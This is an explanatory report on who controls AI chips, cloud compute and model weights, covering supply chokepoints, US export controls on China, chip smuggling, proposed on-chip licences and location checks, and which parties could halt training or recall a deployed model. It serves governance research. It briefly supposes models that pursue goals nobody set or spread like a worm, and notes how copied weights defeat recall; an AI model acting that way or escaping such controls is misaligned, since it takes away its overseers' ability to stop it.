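# Who holds decisive leverage over AI compute and deployed models

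## What leverage over AI systems means and when it is decisive

Building and running advanced AI systems takes large numbers of specialised chips, whose processing capacity is called compute. A small number of companies and governments make, own, rent out and regulate most of it. Researchers in AI governance (the study of the rules and institutions that shape AI) have asked whether this would let a chip maker, a cloud company, an AI developer or a state stop a dangerous AI system, change how it behaves or slow the development of its successors. A system might be dangerous, for example, because it helped people to design biological weapons or pursued goals that nobody had set it.

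Leverage here means the ability to stop or change what others do by withholding or altering something they need. States have long sought leverage over strategic production, the making of goods such as oil and uranium that they control because they consider them essential to war or national power. Leverage over AI can come from withholding new chips, access to chips already installed, or the trained model itself, and different parties control each of these.

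### From the chip factory to the running model

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, is a frontier developer, a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day. It gets its chips through a chain of other firms. A designer, most often Nvidia, designs the chip. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the advanced ones. To do so it needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and which only the Dutch company ASML builds. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) puts Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics chips at over 90% and notes that ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. A stage of supply like this, with few suppliers and no quick substitute, is called a chokepoint.

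The finished chips go into data centres, which house, power and cool them. Five companies, the hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle), owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to *Hyperscalers control most compute*, by the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI rents almost all of its compute, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*.

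Chips differ in speed, so any count of them needs a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is the number of 8-bit operations a chip can theoretically perform per second divided by the figure for Nvidia's H100, 1,979 trillion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew from 103,000 H100e in 2023 to 386,000 in 2024 and about 1.7 million in 2025.

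OpenAI uses its rented chips for training runs, the computations that produce or improve a model. The first stage, pre-training, takes the most computation and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A lighter stage, post-training, then refines the result. The finished model is a file of numbers called weights. For the leading open models, this file is about one terabyte, according to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), small enough to fit on a portable hard drive. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. OpenAI keeps the weights of its leading models private, but some developers publish theirs as open-weight models, which anyone can copy.

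Inference, the last stage, is running the finished model to answer requests or carry out tasks. OpenAI serves around one billion users, which requires running a great many copies at once. All the copies of a model, or of one developer's models, running at a given time are called a model fleet. In 2025 about half of OpenAI's compute went to inference and the other half to research and training. OpenAI could switch ChatGPT off within the day because it holds the weights and the software around them. Its cloud providers could also do so, if they all acted, because they hold the machines. Nvidia, TSMC and ASML could not, because chips already delivered keep working without them.

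That last point depends on the difference between stock, the chips already installed, and flow, the new chips made in a given period. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million were in operation, assuming that a chip takes three months to go from sale to use. This implies that about 4 million were sold in the last quarter. If every factory had closed at the end of the year, the 16 million would have kept running and the other 4 million would still have come into operation.

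### Why compute and not data or algorithms

Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, make what has become the standard case for treating compute as the point of control. They argue first that compute matters. The amount developers used to train notable systems doubled about every six months after 2010, and performance on basic training measures has improved smoothly as compute, data and model size have grown, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Better algorithms and more data also help, but developers cannot reach the frontier without the chips.

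The argument's second step is that a government could govern compute because of four properties. The first is that compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, sits in a building that may cover several football fields, and needs cooling, permits and a large power connection, whereas an algorithm can sit on a laptop. But detection has limits. An owner might put a site underground, and a data centre full of AI chips looks much like one full of ordinary servers from the outside. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore prefer tracking chips from the factory onwards to relying on finding secret buildings.

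Compute is also excludable. Whoever physically possesses a chip can keep others from using it, as a last resort by unplugging it from the network or the power supply. Data and algorithms are hard to restrict once released, because copying them costs almost nothing and deleting the original leaves the copies in place. In the 1970s, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

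Compute is also quantifiable. A regulator can count a site's chips and use their rated speed to calculate what the site is capable of. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. At full rated speed, 20,000 H100s would take about 29 days to perform that many operations, and in practice they would take a good deal longer because real runs fall short of the rated speed. There is no similar calculation for a research team's skill. However, Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, observes that the US, the EU and the UK all lack an independent technical means of verifying the figures that developers report.

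The fourth property is the concentrated supply chain of Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which leaves few companies to monitor. Sastry and colleagues compared the inputs to AI and the finished model on all four properties, using ratings based on their own judgement rather than measurements.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
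| Excludability | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Few companies can produce a frontier model, but a trained model is a file, and its copies are hard to find and count. The argument is therefore strongest for models that nobody has trained yet.

Even there, the leverage weakens over time, because better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given capability requires. The estimates that Barnett collects range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 per year. At the low end, a model that takes 30,000 chips to train today would take about 370 in four years. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that the frontier advances too, so the most capable model of the day will still need an enormous cluster as long as scaling keeps improving models. This is a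 good answer to concerns about who leads, but a poor one to concerns about a fixed danger, such as help with a pathogen, which does not become safer because better models exist.

Two later lines of work question how far governance can rely on detecting training. Developers have found ways to train with less communication between chips, so several sites, or many small ones, can share a run. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) leaves open whether these methods can keep pace with the hyperscalers' conventional runs. Training is also no longer the only source of capability. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), compute governance as practised governs training, whereas models now also gain ability from longer reasoning and repeated attempts when they run. Barnett replies that if dangerous results take a great deal of inference, they may still be feasible only on large clusters that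 are already monitored, but nobody yet knows how much inference would require such clusters.

### Seeing, denying and directing

A holder of leverage may be able to do three different things, and the ability to do one says little about the others.

A cloud company may see what its customers are running. It can probably use billing records and basic technical data to distinguish a large training run from inference and tell how much compute each has used (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud*). It cannot tell what data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code. Ansari reports that automatic classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but under cooperative conditions; nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work.

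A party with leverage may deny others access to computing power. A cloud company can refuse a customer, cap its usage or, in an example from Heim and colleagues, shut down a system that starts spreading like a computer worm. A chip maker can only withhold new chips, not those it has already sold. Denial is blunt, because cutting the power to a cluster stops the medical research running on it along with whatever caused the alarm. It also requires no knowledge of what the computers are running, so parties who know very little about AI can use it.

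Leverage may also let its holder change what a model does while it keeps running. The holder can train the model further, filter requests and answers, or remove a tool such as web access. This requires control of the weights and the surrounding software, so for a closed model, normally only the developer can do it. Anyone running an open-weight model can change their own copy but not other people's.

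Governments mostly hold none of the three directly. They have authority over companies that do, which may give them more or less leverage than it appears to.

### Four tests of decisive leverage

In this report, leverage is decisive when it meets four conditions. It covers most of the activity that matters for the purpose, it works in time, those affected cannot replace what they have lost before it matters, and the holder can be brought to use it by conviction, interest or law. The last condition is easy to forget when looking at market shares. Sastry and colleagues point out that cloud companies have a profit motive to grant access too freely, so they would have a regulator make the decision and the company only carry it out.

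Whether a company can stop a training run depends on the residual compute, which is the compute outside the control of those trying to stop it, relative to what the run needs. The company's share of all chips can therefore mislead. Suppose the world has one million identical chips, and a developer needs 20,000 of them for 90 days to train a dangerous model. A company called Alder owns 900,000 chips, or 90%, and refuses to rent him any. He gets 20,000 from the small owners who hold the other 100,000 and finishes nearly on schedule. Even if Alder owned 99%, he could train the model on the remaining 10,000 chips in 180 days. Alder would have delayed him by three months, which might matter a great deal or not at all.

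Now suppose that another dangerous model is already in service, and every copy runs on machines owned by a company called Birch, which has 40% of the chips. The weights, including backups, have never left Birch's buildings. Birch can cut the power in minutes, and a court in its country can order it to. The developer can't use the other 600,000 chips to restore the model, because he has no copy of the weights and would need months to train it again. Birch passes all four tests with less than half of Alder's share of the chips. If there were a copy of the weights on a disk elsewhere, Birch would lose its leverage, because the model could be running again on a few rented chips by that evening.

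### What each safety aim requires

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) distinguishes the capacity to restrict training from the capacity to restrict inference and post-training, since each calls for different measures. The different aims people have in mind when they speak of a brake on AI also call for different measures.

A dangerous model is easiest to stop while it is still in training. Someone has to identify the cluster training it, cut off the developer's access, and make sure no other owner supplies compute instead. A frontier run uses 10,000 or 100,000 chips, which makes it easier to find and stop. Once training ends, stopping the model means controlling or deleting its weights. A developer who deletes them in good faith may still be unable to prove it, because ordinary training leaves many copies and intermediate versions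 on many machines. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

Slowing all frontier training requires denying compute broadly, but it takes little knowledge of any single model. Speed matters less here, so leverage over the flow of new chips is more useful. Barnett and colleagues consider a moratorium on chip production, which would not affect existing chips. They expected AI compute to grow tenfold within two years, which meant that most of the chips for later models did not yet exist. They suggested that such a moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without limits on research. That estimate looks optimistic. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that only very tight caps on compute would dramatically slow algorithmic progress, and Barnett wrote in 2026 that restraint for more than a few months would probably require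 some restrictions on research.

Recalling a model already in use is the most demanding case, because the recall has to reach every copy, perhaps within hours, and control over new chips does not help. The developer of a closed model that runs only on known machines can recall it by ceasing to serve it, as in the shutdown of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Recalling an open-weight model would require finding every group of a few chips on which someone might run it. Scher and Thiergart see most promise in closely monitoring a single data centre and securing it well enough to keep the weights inside, which can only work for weights that have not yet left.

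## Chip supply: control over compute that does not yet exist

The companies that could cut off the supply of new chips differ in how soon a refusal to sell would affect customers and in how long they would need to build a replacement. The best evidence on both comes from China, which has worked to replace foreign chips and machinery since the United States began restricting their export.

### The stages of the supply chain

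An AI chip begins with lithography, the printing of circuit patterns on a silicon disc, or wafer. Export controls keep ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China, and Epoch AI thinks Chinese versions are unlikely until after 2030. Until then SMIC, the leading Chinese chip manufacturer, has to use older deep ultraviolet machines. It can print finer patterns with them by exposing each layer several times, but this is slow and expensive.

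ASML's monopoly gives it limited immediate power. If it stopped selling machines tomorrow, TSMC would keep making chips with the ones it has, and only its expansion would be affected. ASML has some leverage over existing factories too, because its staff maintain the machines it has sold.

The next stage is fabrication, where TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced capacity, according to Epoch AI. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, against 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a roughly twofold lead through 2030. But the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12% of advanced wafer output in 2025. Most of the rest went into phones, personal computers and networking equipment. If TSMC had lost half its advanced capacity that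 year, the remaining half would still have been about four times what those four companies needed, and they could have outbid the phone makers for it. This margin is shrinking as newer AI chips move to TSMC's most advanced processes.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data, has no such cushion. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it, and the same four designers bought over 90% of it by value in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes all three suppliers as effectively sold out and forecasts that the shortage will last through 2027. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. Because there is no spare supply, AI chip output would fall within months if even one of the three withdrew.

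TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, which joins the processor and its memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Packaging was the tightest stage of production in late 2024, but the shortage eased because TSMC raised its capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. An established supplier can evidently expand capacity quickly, but that does not help customers it refuses to serve.

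Nvidia is probably easier to replace than the firms that supply it. Its chips account for just over 60% of total AI compute in Epoch AI's data. That is lower than its 90% share of data-centre graphics chips because the count also includes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* report that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, doubled its shipments in a single quarter, to 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026. If Nvidia alone refused to sell, its customers could switch to chips like these, though they would have to rewrite some software. They would not have that option if TSMC or the memory makers refused, because Google's and Amazon's chips depend on the same suppliers.

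### What a halt in production would change

Epoch AI estimates that total AI compute has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. At that rate, a stock of 1 unit today would become 3.3 units next year. If all of these suppliers stopped at once, the additional 2.3 units, about 70% of next year's total, would not be made. More generally, if the stock grows by a factor *g* each year, the share of the stock *t* years from now that does not yet exist is 1 − 1/*g*^*t*.

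The result depends on the growth rate, which is uncertain. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) gives a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1 times a year, which would mean that 63% to 76% of next year's compute has not yet been made. Growth also seems to have slowed. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If the total stock now grows at that pace, 60% of next year's compute has not yet been made.

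| Time from now | Share not yet made, at 2.5 times a year | Share not yet made, at 3.3 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 37% | 45% |
| 1 year | 60% | 70% |
| 2 years | 84% | 91% |

These figures overstate what a halt would achieve in its first year, because much of the compute they count as not yet made is already in production. TSMC makes the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before. If TSMC stopped making processors today but the later stages continued, finished chips would keep shipping for nearly four months, and at the growth rates above, the stock of compute would still rise by a third or more. A year after the halt, the stock would be about half what it would otherwise have been. Stopping packaging instead would take effect two months sooner. Stopping ASML's sales would barely reduce the stock within the year.

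A halt would also leave the installed chips running. Chips generally last several years, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* treats retirements as too small to matter much for the total. Most of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 would therefore still be running in 2028, and a developer with access to even a small part of them could keep training models as large as today's. Developers would have to either give up the much larger runs they plan for later years or take chips for them from inference and other customers. A halt may therefore be most of what is needed to address the possible dangers of models ten times larger, but it would do little about those of models that developers can already train.

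### Export controls on China

Nobody has tried to halt chip supply completely. The nearest thing to a test is the American attempt to deny China advanced chips, which began in October 2022. The first rules covered chips that exceeded limits on both calculation speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market that exchanged data more slowly but calculated just as fast. By Epoch AI's count, Nvidia sold about 116,000 H800s in 2023, each equal to one H100-equivalent (H100e).

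In October 2023 the US government dropped the data-exchange criterion and set limits based on processing performance. The revised rule took a year to arrive, but it worked as intended. Nvidia then designed the H20, with 15% of the H100's rated speed, and sold nearly a million of them in 2024. Together these came to only 144,000 H100e, although the H20's fast memory made it more useful for inference than that number suggests.

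The policy has since changed several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped H20 sales by requiring a licence, and in July it promised to grant the licences. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from such chips in China. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Nvidia sold no H20s there in the quarter that ended in July. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying them. In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 in return for 25% of the revenue. The H200 has the same rated speed as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20.

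A year later Nvidia had stopped selling H200s to China and was telling investors to expect no revenue from the country, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (December 2026). Nvidia had still made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October. Export controls apply to shipments, so Chinese companies could lawfully rent advanced chips in data centres abroad. Eastland also reports that the US Commerce Department began to close this gap in November 2026 with a rule meant to keep such companies off clusters large enough to train advanced models.

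Smugglers have supplied China with some of the chips that export rules block. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though a mismatch in customs records is not proof. At $25,000 per H100, the $3.2 billion gap would buy at most 128,000 chips, and fewer after accounting for the cost of the rest of each server. That is under 1% of the world's stock but enough for a frontier training run, and Malaysia is only one smuggling route.

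Court cases also suggest that chips are smuggled on a large scale. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Justice Department broke it up. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the department charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle chips worth billions of dollars. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* quotes a senator's office citing reports of at least eight Chinese networks with deals above $100 million each. These figures cover only known or reported cases, so they don't show how much is smuggled in total.

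### Delay and substitution

Whether the controls have worked depends partly on how well China can do without foreign chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its newest has about half the rated speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Measured in compute, Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100 equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% on the assumptions most favourable to Huawei.

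Even this output depends partly on foreign parts. Epoch AI attributes about 430,000 of the 1.5 million chips to HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled earlier, and another 80,000 to newly smuggled HBM. Half of the total uses a slower kind of memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output might stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable HBM in 2028 as China produced, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

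Stockpiling can delay the effect of a supply cutoff. In December 2024, just before American controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) cut off sales to China, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers. Huawei was still building chips with Samsung memory in 2026. Buyers who see a restriction coming can stockpile a year or two of supply, so a government that wants quick results has to give little warning.

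*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that the controls have gained time and should stay. It argues that if the United States exported three million H200s to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Epoch AI's numbers are compatible with this, since three million H200s would be more than three times Huawei's output for the year. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. According to its *AI chips*, China has received about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022, counting its own chips, against 72% for the United States.

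The opposing argument is that the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips and learn to use them. Hugging Face, which hosts most open-weight models, reports in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to be used for training. The food-delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. A Huawei executive has said that domestic chip firms have largely overcome the American restrictions.

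That last claim is hard to reconcile with the production figures. The more modest version is plausible, but nobody can observe how fast China would have moved without the controls, and Hugging Face itself notes that Chinese chip production was under way years before the AI boom. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, so developers still prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them. The controls have probably increased demand for Huawei's chips, while restrictions on machinery and memory have kept Huawei from meeting that demand.

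China lags much less in AI models than in chips and compute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) expected Chinese models to match American ones that year, while the United States kept a large lead in total compute. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors but level with China in AI models. On Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, is six to seven months behind the closed models.

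Chips still matter. A US congressional committee found that DeepSeek, whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, had used restricted Nvidia chips, so at least some of the Chinese success rests on hardware that the controls failed to block. A shortage of compute may also affect more than the quality of the best model, such as how many users a company can serve and how many experiments its researchers can run. RAND similarly argues that the American lead is important because more chips allow wider use of AI across the economy.

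For safety, though, the quality of the best model may be what matters. A frontier training run needs at most about 100,000 chips, and Huawei alone will make the equivalent of 880,000 H100s this year. That supply is a severe shortage when spread across a country's companies and users, but it would be enough for several large runs if concentrated on one project, even allowing for poorer software. Export controls can hold a state to a small share of the world's compute without preventing it from training a particular dangerous model.

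### Control after the sale

Several proposals would let a chip's maker, or its government, keep some leverage over the chip after selling it.

The least intrusive control is to check where a chip is. One method is to time how long the chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key that no other chip has. No signal travels faster than 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of it, which rules out mainland China. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because network congestion can delay it, and an offline chip sends no reply. In either case, someone has to go and look. Even a perfect check would show only where the chip is, not what it is computing.

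A renewable licence would go further. In one design Ansari describes, the manufacturer builds thousands of small security blocks into the chip, each holding an allowance that runs down as the chip computes. When the allowance is used up, the chip stops until it receives a new licence, which it verifies with a key stored in its permanent memory. Ten thousand such blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors. Another design puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor everything that goes in and out of the AI chip. This design is easier to protect physically, but all its security depends on one component, and nobody has established how much it would slow the chip down.

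With licences of this kind, the issuer could disable a chip remotely by declining to renew its licence. This would extend control from new chip sales to chips already sold. Ansari says such licences still need research. Nvidia's H100 already contains counters that record how many operations it performs, but its engineers built them to find faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's own software. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop secure metering, and that it would take a further 4 years for enough of the world's chips to have it. A programme that began now would reach that point between 2032 and 2034. By then, China may have its own advanced lithography, and buyers may have a supplier whose chips need no American licence.

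In late 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the location of chips for US government audits. The announcement followed a long dispute over whether tracking was possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements then before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who worked on the technical questions, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this.

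The Chip Security Act would make location checks or similar safeguards compulsory for advanced chips sent abroad. Reports differ on how strict the bill is because it allows more than one kind of safeguard. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. It gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism", which may be either a location signal or a periodic inspection at the customer's site. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that an owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the chips beforehand, or bring them back. The objection seems sound, but the department could meet it by choosing location signals or unannounced visits. ZDNet Korea's Korean-language report on the committee's vote, *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과* (2026), explains that the bill does not require manufacturers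 to build in a remote off-switch and lets the department waive some of the rules.

In early December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach it, along with two related measures that Eastland describes, to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H200's, for at least 18 months, and would restrict remote access to advanced chips abroad. A year earlier Nvidia, with White House support, had lobbied successfully against a bill to give American customers first claim on its chips. The leverage depends on Nvidia and the administration being willing to use it, and both can change course again.

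The third measure, the MATCH Act, concerns the machines that make chips. As introduced in April 2026, it would have restricted sales of deep ultraviolet lithography and advanced etching tools to China and given allied governments 150 days to adopt matching rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). After that, the United States would have applied its own rules to foreign goods that contain American technology. An earlier draft would have stopped companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the final version requires them to get American permission. Servicing is the one point in the chain where a supplier already has leverage over equipment it has sold. Withholding maintenance would reduce China's output of new chips, but its existing chips would keep running.

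Any control that manufacturers build into chips from now on would cover only new chips. If every new chip carried a licence and compute kept growing at its current rate, 84% of the world's compute would be under licence after two years. The other 16% would be today's chips, which have no such mechanism and number well over a hundred times what the largest training run now uses.

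## Who owns, hosts and uses the installed chips

Anyone who wants to stop chips already in data centres from running has to act through the companies that own, house or rent them, or through a government with authority over those companies. The chips do not depend on a licence that their manufacturer could withhold.

### Four kinds of control over one chip

A data centre in Abilene, Texas, held about 510,000 H100e in March 2026. According to Epoch AI, Oracle is reportedly buying all the chips there, while Crusoe and Blue Owl own some or all of the site. OpenAI rents computing capacity there and owns no part of the data centre. All four companies are American and the site is in Texas, so American courts and agencies have jurisdiction over all of them.

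Each of these parties could stop a chip in Abilene in a different way. Oracle can lock OpenAI out of the machines and rent them to another customer when the contract ends. Whoever runs the building can cut the power and the cooling. OpenAI decides what the chip computes and can stop its own work. A court can order any of them to act but relies on them to carry out the order.

It can be hard to determine who owns a chip. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, absorbed his AI company xAI in 2026 and with it two large data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2. Microsoft rents some chips from smaller cloud companies and rents them out to its own customers. Epoch AI therefore assigns ownership without strict legal tests, and counts a rented chip as belonging to the cloud company rather than the customer.

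### The hyperscalers' share

No public register of AI chips exists, so Epoch AI infers who owns them from sales. Nvidia has said several times that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated how that half divides among them. Epoch AI checks the analysts' figures against each company's reported capital spending. For example, Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. Epoch AI raised that share to about 13% for 2025, because at 11% Nvidia's products would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's spending while Meta was building AI data centres very fast. It counts all the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves as owned by the company that designed them. To get a range, it runs the calculation many times with different plausible inputs.

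Epoch AI finds on this basis that the five hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. An earlier edition showed the share rising from about 60% to about two thirds. Both the starting and ending figures were lower in that edition, so the difference probably comes mostly from revised estimates, not new purchases. As of late November 2026, Epoch AI's ownership series ended with 2025.

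Google is the largest owner, with about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world's total. About 3.7 million of that comes from its own TPU chips, and most of the rest comes from Nvidia chips. Meta owns about 2.3 million. The largest owner outside the five is probably CoreWeave, with about 850,000, including chips waiting for installation. SpaceX had about 550,000 in Memphis.

Epoch AI's 90% interval for Google runs from about 4.3 to 5.9 million H100e. Such intervals reflect uncertainty about both how many chips exist and who bought them. If Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch AI estimates, all of Nvidia's big customers own more than estimated, so two companies' intervals can overlap even when it is fairly clear which company owns more. The H100e unit adds some error too, because it measures peak speed. Epoch AI notes that memory and software can make a chip more or less useful than its rating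 implies, especially for inference.

### Why country figures disagree

American companies own far more of the world's AI compute than those of any other country. The five American hyperscalers alone own over 70%, and Epoch AI attributes just over 5% to all Chinese companies together. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI counts under unidentified owners in most of its figures. It separately estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China in 2024 and 2025. Adding these to the roughly 1 million that Chinese companies acquired openly would raise China's share to between 7% and 13%.

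Other counts assign compute by location. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* puts 77.6% of compute power in the United States and 10.8% in China. It uses the 482 clusters, from an Epoch AI list of 786, whose location and performance researchers could confirm. It omits clusters that their owners keep secret, and it counts an American company's data centre in Norway as Norwegian.

GZERO Media, citing a report from Oxford University, says that American companies run 87 AI computing hubs, about two thirds of the world's total, while Chinese companies run 39 and European companies six. That would give China about 30% of the hubs, three to six times its share of compute in the other estimates, probably because a count of sites gives a small site the same weight as Abilene. GZERO Media also says that the United States and China together control 90% of the world's computing power, which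 is closer to the other estimates.

The relevant figure depends on what a government wants to do. The owners' nationality shows which government can give the companies orders, and the chips' location shows which can send officers to the data centre. Suppose an American company owns a data centre in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese developer. The US government has authority over the owner, the Malaysian government over the site and the Chinese government over the tenant, and each might be able to stop the work. None of the shares above counts compute that Chinese companies rent abroad as Chinese.

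### Who uses the compute

The companies that own the most compute are not always the ones that use it to build frontier models. In September 2026, Epoch AI also published estimates of how much compute the five largest American developers had available for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. The estimates come with 90% intervals, meaning Epoch AI thinks there is a 5% chance that the true figure is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above.

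| Developer | Median estimate (million H100e) | 90% interval | Main source of its compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

The evidence is stronger for OpenAI than for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converts this into a number of chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services gives a similar result, 1.64 million H100e. The figure for Anthropic rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI may have had reasons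 to distort a competitor's figure. The memo also implies that Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, yet its reported cloud spending that year was only about 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for it, which could explain the difference.

The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, the frontier AI divisions of Google and Meta, are partly guesswork. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI guessed how much of each half DeepMind uses, and estimated DeepMind's share at between a third and two thirds of Google's total. The range for Meta is wider because nobody outside the company knows how it divides its chips between the new lab and the systems that choose ads and posts for Facebook and Instagram.

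The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, about 38% of the 16 million that were probably in operation at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concluded, from slightly earlier figures, that the five probably used less than half. If buyers took six months to install their chips rather than three, only about 12 million would have been running, and the five would have used about half. The rest of the compute goes to recommendation systems, smaller developers, open-weight models, and work on images, sound and biology.

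The figures also leave out some of the compute that runs OpenAI's models. Microsoft runs these models for its own cloud customers on machines that OpenAI may not control, and Epoch AI thinks counting those machines could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run Claude for their cloud customers, but Anthropic's figure already includes that compute because Anthropic pays for it.

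### A rival as landlord

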